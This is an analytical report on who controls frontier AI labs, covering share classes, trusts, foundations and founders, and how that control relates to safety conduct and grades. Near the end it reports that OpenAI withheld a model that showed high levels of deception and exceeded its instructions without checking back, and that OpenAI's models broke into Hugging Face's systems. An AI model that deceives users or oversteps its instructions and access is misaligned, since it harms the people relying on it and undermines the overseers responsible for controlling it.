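Anthropic is the only one of these labs known to have changed its control structure since October 2026. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, and according to Anthropic (2026), the offering closed the next day with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each. Its leaders had never had extra voting power before the listing, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. They now have it through a share structure described in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which drew on the October filing. Four of the share classes determine who owns and controls the company.

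| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| F (a single share) | A company that seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

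The co-founders' financial stake comes entirely from their ordinary shares, about 240 million each. *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026) gives a share price and valuation that imply about 18 billion shares in total.

- Co-founders' shares now: 7 × 240 million = 1.68 billion, or about 9% of the company.
- After they give away the 80% they have pledged: 336 million, or about 2%.

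At the offering price, each founder would still have about $4 billion in Anthropic shares after the gift. The gift would not affect Class F. Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how the group votes. If all seven founders did this, they would together control 50.1% of the general vote with about 0.2% of the cash flow.

For now the founders have more than 50.1% of the general vote, because they can also vote their Class A shares. The non-voting shares of Amazon, Google and the Public Benefit Fund make up about a third of the company, so the founders' 9% is about 14% of the shares that can vote. That adds roughly 7 points and brings their share of the vote to about 57%.

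### When Anthropic's founders disagree

The founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F votes. Four of them can therefore outvote the other three and every outside shareholder, although the four together own only about 5% of the company, or about 1% after the pledged gifts.

If no majority agrees, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders support a merger, three oppose it and one abstains, while 70% of the Class A votes are in favour. The Class F votes split 70 to 30, so the merger gets 70% of the total. Because ordinary shareholders decide the outcome of a deadlock, founders who want to keep control have a reason to settle their differences first. A yes-or-no question can deadlock the seven members only if somebody abstains or has left.

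Class F disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. It has no time limit, so it could last for decades. If only three founders were left and the same majority rule applied, two people could cast the controlling vote. Another Anthropic co-founder, Ben Mann, is not in the group. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reports that the company still considers it fair to call him a co-founder.

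### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The founders control the general vote, but it elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors. The trust elects the other four under separate rights it has held since February, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, a newsletter article based on the final prospectus. One of those four seats needs an additional approval. That seat would be decisive if the directors split according to who elected them, because each side would have three without it.

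The trust has places for five trustees and currently has four:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. The company pays them but gives them no shares, so they lose no money if its value falls.

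Since a board normally appoints and dismisses the chief executive, the trust's four directors could remove Dario Amodei against the founders' wishes if they all agreed, though it is less clear whether the decision would last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the October filing that founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and expects the founders largely to run the company as long as enough of them stay. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. On this reading, the trust has real power when the founders or the staff are divided, but much less when they are united.

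Anthropic's largest outside investors have less formal power than their stakes suggest. Amazon held 14.6% of the company after the offering and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares. If they sell to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares become voting Class A shares, but all Class A holders together share only 49.9% of the votes.

Suppliers may have more influence through contracts than through shares. Anthropic has committed to spending about $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing. Its contracts set out when it can draw on suppliers' financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Zinner cautions that the existence of suppliers' contractual rights is not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

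### OpenAI and its foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and a nonprofit still controls it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and held about 26% of the new company. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them, so it doesn't need a majority of the shares to control the company.

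The foundation's stake has probably shrunk since then. According to Gulf News' *Backed by elite VCs, Anthropic races toward Wall Street*, OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it was heading for a valuation of $852 billion after raising $122 billion. If all that money bought new shares and the foundation bought none, its stake would have fallen from 26% to about 22%. Its power to appoint the board would not have changed.

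Altman is a co-founder and the chief executive, but he received no shares in the restructuring. His influence comes from his position and from people's willingness to follow him, so a table of shareholdings does not show it.

OpenAI's nonprofit board removed Altman, a founder, in November 2023, but reinstated him within a week after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Three of the four directors who had removed him then left the board. Their legal authority to remove him was never in serious doubt, but employees and a business partner with no votes forced the board to reverse its decision.

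The foundation is also less separate from the company than its legal form suggests. At the restructuring, nearly all its directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The foundation's board chooses its own members, as Anthropic's trustees do, so investors can't vote them out. Musk, another OpenAI co-founder, sued, claiming the company had betrayed its original nonprofit mission. A federal court dismissed the case in May 2026 after a jury trial, and Musk said he would appeal.

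OpenAI's foundation seems to matter more for control than Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, although Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) describes that status as the bigger deal. A public benefit corporation must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, which for Anthropic is the responsible development of advanced AI. This duty affects what directors should consider, but OpenAI's foundation chooses the directors themselves. OpenAI's operating company is also a public benefit corporation, so the status doesn't distinguish the two labs.

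### Labs in more familiar categories

Meta is a standard dual-class firm whose founder, Zuckerberg, is both CEO and board chair. Unlike Musk, he has no special protection from dismissal by the board, but he holds a majority of the votes and can replace any director who tries to remove him.

Alphabet is also a dual-class firm, but a hired executive, Sundar Pichai, runs it rather than its controllers, Page and Brin. In Shill's 2023 figures, Page and Brin had a voting majority only if they voted together. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, co-founded the original DeepMind, but he heads a subsidiary, so a study that used only the parent company's data would not count him as a founder-CEO.

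This separation matters for a common defence of unequal votes. In *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, a commentary written with Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, Tian (2026) argues that a dominant controller solves the problem of hired managers whom scattered shareholders can't supervise. That argument could apply to Alphabet, where two founders can supervise a hired chief executive, but not to SpaceX or Meta, where the controller is also the manager and the other shareholders can't remove him.

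Microsoft is the only widely held company in the table. It has one class of voting shares and a hired chief executive, Satya Nadella. Its largest shareholders are fund managers that each hold less than a tenth of the shares. Some pass the 5% threshold for control mentioned earlier, but none can choose the board alone.

DeepSeek is private and publishes much less. Its founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, held about 84% of it through two holding companies in 2024. If that is still roughly right, the gap between his voting power and his financial stake is much smaller than for any other founder in the table. He is more like the majority owners of private European firms that Faccio and colleagues studied than like Zuckerberg or Musk.

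The labs also own parts of one another. Google holds stakes in Anthropic and SpaceX. Microsoft, which has a large stake in OpenAI, bought Anthropic shares in November. Neither company's Anthropic shares carry a general vote, so both share in a competitor's profits without formal control over it.

### Arrangements outside the usual categories

Anthropic would be hard to enter in a standard dataset. A researcher who went by the general vote would record the seven founders as the controlling shareholder, with about 57% of the votes and 9% of the cash flow, a wedge of 48 points. But the trust elects most of the board, and a researcher who went by that would record the trust instead. The trust has no cash-flow rights, so studies that divide votes by cash flow could not include it without dividing by zero.

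Companies used trusts and foundations to keep control before the AI labs did. At the New York Times Company, a family trust holds most of a class of shares that elects about 70% of the directors. But the trust serves a family that has its own money in the company, while Anthropic's trustees have no money in Anthropic. OpenAI is closer to Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker, where a foundation has about 28% of the shares and 77% of the votes. But that foundation has controlled an established business for decades, while OpenAI's foundation took its present form only in 2025.

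Control by a group that isn't one family is also unusual. Most studies of family firms add relatives' shares together and treat the family as a single owner. Any four of Anthropic's founders can outvote the rest, so control could pass from one set of four to another without anyone selling a share. Treating the founders as a single owner would hide this. Alphabet's two founders are easier to classify, because neither had a majority without the other.

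Under a looser definition, which counts any company with a founder on its board as a family firm, SpaceX, Meta, Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI would all qualify. OpenAI would qualify through Altman's board seat, although he received no shares in the company and can't choose any of its directors. Anthropic would also meet a definition that requires several relatives to take part, since Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, its president, are two of its seven founders.

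## Which findings carry over to AI labs and which break down

Most of the evidence on founders and controlling shareholders comes from companies whose failures mainly cost money. Some of it should still hold at frontier AI labs, where powerful founders will probably also produce more extreme results, both good and bad. The evidence gives much less reason to expect that founders with concentrated wealth will be cautious about a catastrophe, or that labs will be safe because founding families have a good record on tax and local pollution.

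### Four conditions for using a finding

A finding from ordinary firms is a good guide to AI labs if:

- the person who decides has similar incentives
- any loss falls on the same people
- the study measured the outcome in question
- the same outside pressures apply.

These conditions are hard to meet. For example, risk rose at American firms whose insiders sold shares but kept control, but that is little evidence of whether a lab's founder would release a dangerous model after selling shares. The study measured only risk to investors. The insiders' projects could lose money for them and their investors, while a dangerous model could mostly hurt strangers. When a condition fails, the finding becomes weaker evidence or none at all, but its opposite doesn't become true.

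| Finding | Similar incentives | Same people lose | Right outcome measured | Same outside pressures | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners with concentrated wealth are cautious | At some labs | No | No | Partly | Weakly for catastrophes, better for debt and other business risks |
| Powerful founders have more extreme results | Mostly | No | Partly | Partly | Probably, but the size is unknown |
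| Founder-led firms innovate more | Mostly | Partly | No | Partly | For new products more than for safety |
| Secure founders can plan for the long term | Partly | No | No | No | Only as freedom to go slower or faster |
| Founding families have good legal records | No | Partly | No | No | Weakly, except for long-established laws |

### Caution from concentrated wealth

Concentrated wealth should still make a founder cautious about ordinary choices at a lab, such as how much to borrow. It gives much less protection against catastrophes, because limited liability caps what the founder can lose.

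Many founders would also still be rich if their lab failed. The mean-variance formula works with percentages of wealth, so it treats a fall from $20 billion to $1 billion the same as a fall from $200,000 to $10,000, though only the second would change how the person lives. A founder who mainly wants to stay comfortable may therefore take much more risk than the formula implies, even with 95% of their wealth in one company.

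Broughman and Wansley (2023) argue in *Risk-Seeking Governance* that investors can make founders even bolder. A venture capital fund, which buys shares in many start-ups, can withstand many failures if one or two of its companies grow at least tenfold. A founder has only one company and would rather not take that kind of risk with it. Broughman and Wansley think the two sides reach an unspoken bargain. The founder pursues very fast growth, and the investors let the founder sell some shares early and keep the job if the company struggles, and soften the consequences for the founder if it fails. The public bears part of the extra risk without compensation.

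The early sale can work even if it is small. A founder with 90% of their wealth in the firm who sells a tenth of the stake still has 81% of that wealth in it, far above the 40% at which the owner in the earlier example would accept the riskier project. But the sale may raise enough money to live on for life, and the founder may then worry much less about losing the rest.

Preferred shares, which give investors the first claim on the proceeds when a start-up is sold, also encourage founders to gamble. If a modest success would leave a founder's ordinary shares worthless, the founder has more reason to try for a very large success. When Trados, a translation software company, sold for $60 million, its investors had a first claim of about $57.9 million and a bonus plan gave three managers, including the founder, $7.8 million, so the ordinary shareholders received nothing.

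Broughman and Wansley use a theoretical model, court cases and examples of well-known start-ups to explain how investors could overcome a founder's caution, but they don't measure how often this happens. Their account also fits private labs better than listed ones, whose founders can sell shares on the stock market without an investor's help.

### A catastrophe that would also kill the founder

Limited liability doesn't protect founders from dying, so if an AI system could kill everyone, they would have a strong personal reason to prevent it, however rich they were. This argument is more convincing than the one about wealth, but it doesn't favour founder control in particular, because hired executives and trustees also want to stay alive.

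How cautious the fear of death makes a founder depends on how dangerous the founder thinks a release is. Suppose a founder would accept up to a 1% chance of dying in exchange for the money, fame and scientific achievement of being first, and that releasing a model would raise the chance of a fatal catastrophe by 3 percentage points. A founder who estimates that increase correctly will hold the model back, but one who is equally afraid of death and puts it at 0.5 points will release it.

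Such mistakes matter more when any one of several labs could cause the catastrophe. If each of five founders independently has a 20% chance of underestimating the danger this badly, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

Founders may also compare continuing with leaving the field to others. Suppose a founder thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if their lab continues and 11% if it stops and less careful rivals take the lead. Continuing then looks safer, even to a founder who cares only about avoiding catastrophe. Every founder who believes their own lab is the most careful can reason this way, though at most one of them can be right about that.

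Even a founder with an accurate estimate of the risk may accept more danger than the public would, because the founder gains far more from success. If the founder would accept a 1% chance of death and most other people only 0.01%, they will disagree about every release whose risk falls between those figures.

There is little evidence of what founders believe. Founders of large companies tend to be too optimistic about earnings, but they may judge rare disasters differently. Lichtenberg notes that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies describe risks in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show how likely the founders think a catastrophe is.

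Fear of death also deters founders only from risking disasters that could kill them. If criminals used an AI model to attack hospitals in another country, the lab's founder would probably remain alive and rich.

### Controllers with no money at stake

Anthropic's trustees elect most of its board but hold no shares, so concentrated wealth can't make them cautious about the company. In the mean-variance formula, every project has a value of zero to a person with none of their wealth in the firm, so the formula predicts neither caution nor boldness.

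Legal scholars disagree about how these controllers will behave. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, expects them to be too weak. A lab can give outsiders formal control to protect the public, but it still needs money from investors, computers from large technology companies and the founders' skills. An investor could demand an early release as a condition of further funding, and a valued founder could threaten to leave. Even trustees who care only about the public might give in if they thought the lab would otherwise collapse and leave society worse off.

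Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, agree that such people may do too little but warn that they may also do too much. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted a board that chose its own members and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, the board announced that it would not renew the Israeli licensee's contract. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute that followed, then gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel, the opposite of what the board wanted.

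Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the attempt to fire Sam Altman at OpenAI. The directors put investors' money at risk, Altman returned, and some of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start possible competitors. They argue that in both cases the people guarding the mission harmed investors and set back the mission.

Two cases are too few to show that this will usually happen, and Ben & Jerry's board had worked with Unilever for about two decades before the public dispute. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The OpenAI case supports Weiss at least as well. The directors failed because employees and Microsoft had more leverage than they did, and a board that acts boldly without that leverage can overreach and still achieve too little.

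Anthropic's shareholders can dismiss its trustees by a large enough majority, a power that Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". It limits the harm trustees could do to investors but also makes the trustees less able to resist investors. Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, before the listing gave the founders most of the general vote. If Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees together can now overrule the trust, the kill switch also protects the founders.

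### Powerful founders and extreme results

The evidence that powerful chief executives produce more extreme results should carry over to AI labs better than the evidence on wealth. Adams and colleagues' explanation is that an executive who can decide alone has more influence on the result. This doesn't depend on how rich the executive is or who bears the loss, and it applies whether the decision concerns an acquisition, a safety budget or a model's release date.

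Founders of AI labs may have less freedom than their votes alone would give them, because investors and suppliers can force them to compromise. But informal power can also strengthen a founder, as it did when OpenAI's staff helped reinstate Altman. The studies of other firms measured profits and share returns, so they support the direction of the effect on safety but not its size.

Investors can often tolerate extreme results. If a venture fund puts equal amounts into ten start-ups, nine fail completely and the tenth grows thirtyfold, the fund triples its money. But for the public, successes at nine AI labs can't make up for an irreversible catastrophe at a tenth.

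However, a wider spread of risk between labs is not always more dangerous. If any lab could cause the catastrophe and each lab's chance of doing so is small, the total risk is roughly the sum of the labs' risks. Five labs with a 1% risk each are about as dangerous as one lab with a 5% risk and four with none.

Greater variation in how *careful* labs are adds danger if each further loss of care raises risk by more than the last. Suppose labs are scored from 0 to 100 on how careful they are, a lab that scores 50 has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and every 25 points lost makes that chance ten times as large.

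| Care scores at five labs | Average score | Chance that at least one causes a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50 | 0.5% |
| 25, 50, 50, 50, 75 | 50 | 1.3% |
| 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 | 50 | 11% |

The least careful lab accounts for about nine-tenths of the risk in the last row. These figures are only an illustration, because nobody knows how risk varies with care. But a lab's first precautions are probably its most effective, which would also concentrate risk in the least careful lab.

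Very careful founders could offset some of this danger if their methods spread. If one lab published a technique that halved the risk at all five, the total in the last row would fall from 11% to 5.5%. Most of the benefit depends on the least careful lab adopting the technique, and its founder may be the hardest to persuade.

### Innovation and technical knowledge

Firms produce fewer patents after losing a founder, so founder-led labs may well develop more capable models than they would under other leaders. But patents and research budgets are poor measures of whether those models are safe. Suppose a lab doubles its research budget from $10 billion to $20 billion but still spends $1 billion of it on safety. A study that measures innovation by research spending would rate the lab as more innovative, even though safety's share of the budget had fallen from 10% to 5%.

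A founder's technical knowledge may be more useful. Weiss writes that decision-makers may make unsafe decisions because they ignore a known problem for money or prestige, or because they don't understand the problem. Outside directors have less to gain from ignoring problems, but they depend on others for information and may miss more of them. A founder on the board may know the product much better.

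With invented figures, it is easy to see why either could be the safer choice.

| Who decides | Serious problems missed | Noticed problems ignored | Serious problems that reach the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 10% | 20% | 28% |
| Founder under greater commercial pressure | 10% | 30% | 37% |
| Outside director | 30% | 5% | 33.5% |
| Outside director with all the founder's knowledge | 10% | 5% | 14.5% |

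The last arrangement is by far the safest, but it requires founders to share unwelcome information with someone who can stop them, and a founder who controls the board has little need to do that.

Some founders will also know less about AI than the research on innovation might suggest. Zuckerberg founded a social network, so his long experience at Meta is weaker evidence that he understands advanced AI than equally long experience at a company founded to build it would be.

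Founders can also help a firm keep its researchers. Lee, Kim and Bae found that inventors left firms after their founders died suddenly. But at OpenAI, safety-minded researchers left after the founder kept his job. Founders may be good at keeping people who share their priorities, which helps safety only if safety is one of those priorities.

### Freedom from short-term pressure

Secure voting control protects a founder from shareholders who want quick profits. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described how such pressure can destroy a company's social commitments, in a process they call amoral drift. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, sets out the steps:

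1. A buyer offers to take over a company and raise its profits by abandoning an expensive commitment, such as cleaner production.
2. Each small shareholder knows that their own decision is unlikely to affect the result, so even those who value the commitment sell.
3. Boards that want to avoid a takeover abandon such commitments first.

High-vote shares remove the threat of a takeover. Newspapers are a precedent. Shill cites commentators who say leading American papers adopted unequal voting rights so they could make decisions for non-financial reasons.

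However, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that employees and suppliers who own shares threaten OpenAI's and Anthropic's missions more than ordinary shareholders do, because a lab can't operate without its employees and suppliers. OpenAI's employees had a lot of money at stake when the board dismissed Altman. A sale of their shares that closed a few months later valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Giving the founder more votes would not have made OpenAI less dependent on those employees or on Microsoft.

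The need for money also limits what a secure founder can do. Suppose a lab has $30 billion in cash, spends $5 billion a month and earns $3 billion a month, so its cash will last 15 months without new funding. If it delays its next model by six months for safety tests and loses $1.5 billion in revenue in each of those months, its cash will last 10.5 months instead, however many votes the founder has. Founders of companies with profitable older businesses, such as Meta and Alphabet, can wait longer, so research on long-term planning applies better to them.

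Outside investors may want a company to gamble as well as to hurry. In 2015, the software company Good Technology turned down an offer of $825 million because its board hoped for more from a stock market listing. The listing never happened, and six months later the company sold for $425 million, of which ordinary shareholders received about $40 million. They sued, saying that directors from investment funds had held out for a large success at ordinary shareholders' expense. The case settled for $52 million without a trial.

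OpenAI previously capped investors' profits to weaken the profit motive. Weiss doubts that such caps help much. Large technology companies may invest to get early access to models or to sell computing power, and a cap on profits from their shares doesn't affect those gains. A cap could even discourage safety work that pays off later.

For example, suppose an investor would receive 80 if a lab released a model now. If the lab tested it for another year first, the investor would have an equal chance of receiving 200 or 20, an average of 110. Capping the investor's payout at 100 lowers that average to 60, so the investor prefers an immediate release. If releasing early were the bigger financial gamble, the cap would make waiting more attractive.

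Competition is a harder problem because one founder's restraint may do little good. Fried and Reiter expect labs without mission guardians to take up any profitable work that a more careful lab refuses. Suppose the risk to everyone depends on which lab first builds a very powerful system, and a careful lab and its rival are equally likely to be first. If the careful lab's system carries a 2% risk and the rival's carries 4%, the overall risk is 3%. By slowing down, the careful lab can cut its own risk to 1%, but this makes the rival more likely to be first.

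| Careful lab's chance of being first after it slows down | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5% |
| 33% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.4% |

In this example, slowing down makes the world safer only if the careful lab keeps at least a one-in-three chance of being first. The case for restraint is much stronger if the rival slows down too. A founder with secure control can agree with a rival that both will slow down, and keep to the agreement without fearing a shareholder revolt, though competition law may limit such agreements.

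The same security lets a founder ignore shareholders who want the lab to be more careful. Studies of dual-class firms can't predict whether a founder will choose speed or caution, because they measured patents, spending and share prices at companies where moving faster seldom endangered the public. Broughman and Wansley give some reason to expect speed. They argue that investors offer founders job security in exchange for taking more risk.

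### Good legal records and thin regulation

Founding families' better record on tax and local pollution seems to depend partly on heirs and local reputation, which matter less to technology founders. Lab founders may still care about how history will remember them. That could make them careful to avoid a disaster, but also eager to be first.

Regulation matters even more, because a firm can have a record of violations only where there are laws to break. Rules written for frontier AI are new and cover only part of what labs do. Suppose a chemical company and an AI lab each do ten harmful things. Eight of the chemical company's acts are illegal and inspectors detect 40% of those, while two of the lab's are illegal and inspectors detect 20% of those. On average, the chemical company will have 3.2 recorded violations and the lab 0.4, an eightfold difference even though both did the same number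 of harmful things.

Thin regulation also removes some of the reasons to behave well. For an owner with a valuable reputation, losing the inspectors matters more than losing the fine. In the earlier example, a family gave up an illegal gain of 10 because a 40% chance of detection meant an expected loss of 20, including 8 from the fine. Without the fine, the expected loss would be 12, which would still deter the family. But if there were no inspectors either and the chance of exposure fell to 10%, the expected loss would be only 3, too little to deter the family.

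Broughman and Wansley list defying regulators among the risks that venture-backed start-ups have taken to grow quickly. A founder from that background may treat an unclear rule as an opportunity, whereas the family behind an old firm would see it as a threat to its reputation.

Findings about securities law carry over better, because a listed lab must follow the same rules on accounts and public statements as any other listed company. The SEC's apparent interest in famous founders should also extend to those who run labs. Such oversight would help protect investors from misleading claims, including claims about safety, but a lab could still release a dangerous model after describing it accurately.

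### Whether company law can fill the gap

Some scholars think that company law already partly regulates AI. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a set of slides for a conference in Hamburg, cites Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. Two founders with different ideas about how to build AI fought over charitable purpose, directors' duties and control of a company, and neither took the dispute to Congress. The court dismissed Musk's claims. The case shows that company law can bring such a conflict before a court, but not that it makes labs safer.

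Company law mostly lets directors be careful but doesn't require it. Weiss argues that directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation can already put safety ahead of immediate profit if they can plausibly say that this will benefit shareholders in the long run. Courts rarely question such judgements. Broughman and Wansley find that courts are just as reluctant to interfere when directors take large business risks, unless someone can show disloyalty. Founders therefore have much the same legal protection whether they delay a model or rush it out.

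The public can't enforce the duties of a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that Delaware lets only shareholders who own at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth, sue over those duties.

Tallarita (2023), in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, drew lessons from the events at OpenAI. One, according to Board Agenda, is that a company serious about its social purpose must limit the power of both investors and executives. Founder control limits only the power of investors, so it would not meet that standard. Hinks (2023), in *Avoiding AI catastrophe is ‘beyond corporate governance’*, reports that Tallarita also thinks corporate governance can't handle catastrophic risks from AI and that public governance is inevitable.

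Weiss fears that strict governance structures could drive away the money and talent a lab needs for responsible work, and suggests that some may serve mainly as public relations. Fried and Reiter are also doubtful. They expect few companies to choose guardians whom investors can't remove, so they advise regulators not to rely on such guardians. Public rules could bind every lab in a country, including those whose founders would never accept an outside check, but not rivals abroad.

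## Safety conduct of AI labs compared by type of control

In the most recent independent safety grades, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek rank below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At each of the three lower-ranked labs, a founder runs the company and holds most of the votes. This is consistent with the concern that nobody can overrule a founder with voting control, but the comparison covers only six labs, which also differ in many other ways.

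### Grades, commitments and signatures

The grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (summer 2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. It sorted this evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. A company's overall score is its average across the domains, on the American university scale where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

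Anthropic came first with only a C+. The Chinese labs Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87) scored just below Meta, and the French lab Mistral came last with 0.33.

In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, such as testing models for dangerous abilities. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. Meta met 20, fewer than the other four labs in the table below but more than the average company, which met 16. Apple, which has no controlling shareholder, met only four. Meta was two indicators behind Microsoft, a small gap given that the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions.

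The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the whole code, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). Signing doesn't reliably predict safety grades, since Mistral signed the whole code and ranked last. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, so Meta's refusal mainly affects how it proves compliance.

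California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will assess and limit severe risks. Of the seven labs in the table, only DeepSeek has none. The law can't explain most of this pattern, because METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists versions of the other six labs' frameworks that predate it. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers SB 53 as background but did not test whether labs comply with it.

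| Lab | Who controls it | Safety index score | White House commitments | EU code | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust and seven founders | 2.66 | 24 of 30 | Signed | Yes |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation | 2.28 | 25 of 30 | Signed | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Two founders, with a hired chief executive | 2.01 | 23 of 30 | Signed | Yes |
| Microsoft | Nobody | Not graded | 22 of 30 | Signed | Yes |
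| Meta | Founder-CEO | 1.32 | 20 of 30 | Refused | Yes |
| xAI | Founder-CEO | 0.65 | Not scored | Safety chapter only | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Founder-CEO | 0.47 | Not scored | Not signed | No |

### Checks on the people in charge

If founder control makes labs less safe because nobody can overrule the founder, founder-controlled labs should differ most from other labs in who can stop a release. The index's reviewers found weak checks at two of the founder-controlled labs. xAI's framework names no one with authority to decide and no oversight body, and Meta's gives the board no power over releases.

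OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and reviewers couldn't tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Anthropic has more formal checks, including a named officer responsible for its framework and outside reviews of its risk reports.

Employees can also act as a check. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a policy to protect whistleblowers. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the company had enforced an agreement that stopped a critic from speaking against it. Reviewers found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also treated dissenting staff worse than their policies promised, so this problem isn't specific to founder-controlled labs either.

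Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have created a durable replacement. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had also undermined other labs' frameworks. The same four labs reversed earlier bans on military use. Competition explains these changes better than control does, because they happened at labs with very different controllers.

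Grades can also change without a change in control. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, while Zuckerberg and Musk stayed in control. The low grades aren't new, however. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had some of the worst grades for existential safety in the winter edition. This only weakly confirms the summer grades, because the two editions share most of their indicators and reviewers.

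### Decisions to hold back a model

Delaying a model can be better evidence of caution than publishing a policy, because it usually costs the lab revenue. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. The model was also willing to exceed its instructions without checking back.

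OpenAI has no controlling founder, so the decision fits the pattern in the grades. But a model that deceives its users is a poor product, so even a founder who cared only about profit might have shelved it. OpenAI was also under political pressure. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

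Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had already stopped training new models for two weeks in the summer, after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took a week to find out about the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, gives a further reason for caution: early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack abilities.

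Anthropic, which had the best grade, carried on while OpenAI, which had the second-best, paused. Days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had insisted that it didn't need to slow down because its safety measures were solid enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic may have been right, since the break-in was OpenAI's, so the episode doesn't show which lab is more careful.

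Labs limited some releases because the government asked or ordered them to. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes a request to open access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer because of security concerns. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) compares this with an earlier government directive that restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Counting these cases as caution by the labs would credit their controllers with decisions the government made.

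A lab also can't hold back a dangerous model unless it has built one and tested it well enough to notice the danger. Reviewers found large gaps in xAI's tests and almost nothing to assess at DeepSeek. If such a lab never announced a delay, its models might be less dangerous, or it might not have tested them adequately.

### How little six labs can prove

Suppose control has no effect on safety and the six labs with both a known controller and a grade are ranked at random. Meta, xAI and DeepSeek would then fill the bottom three places one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three labs from six. If the reviewers had also graded Microsoft and placed it above Meta, the chance would be one in 35.

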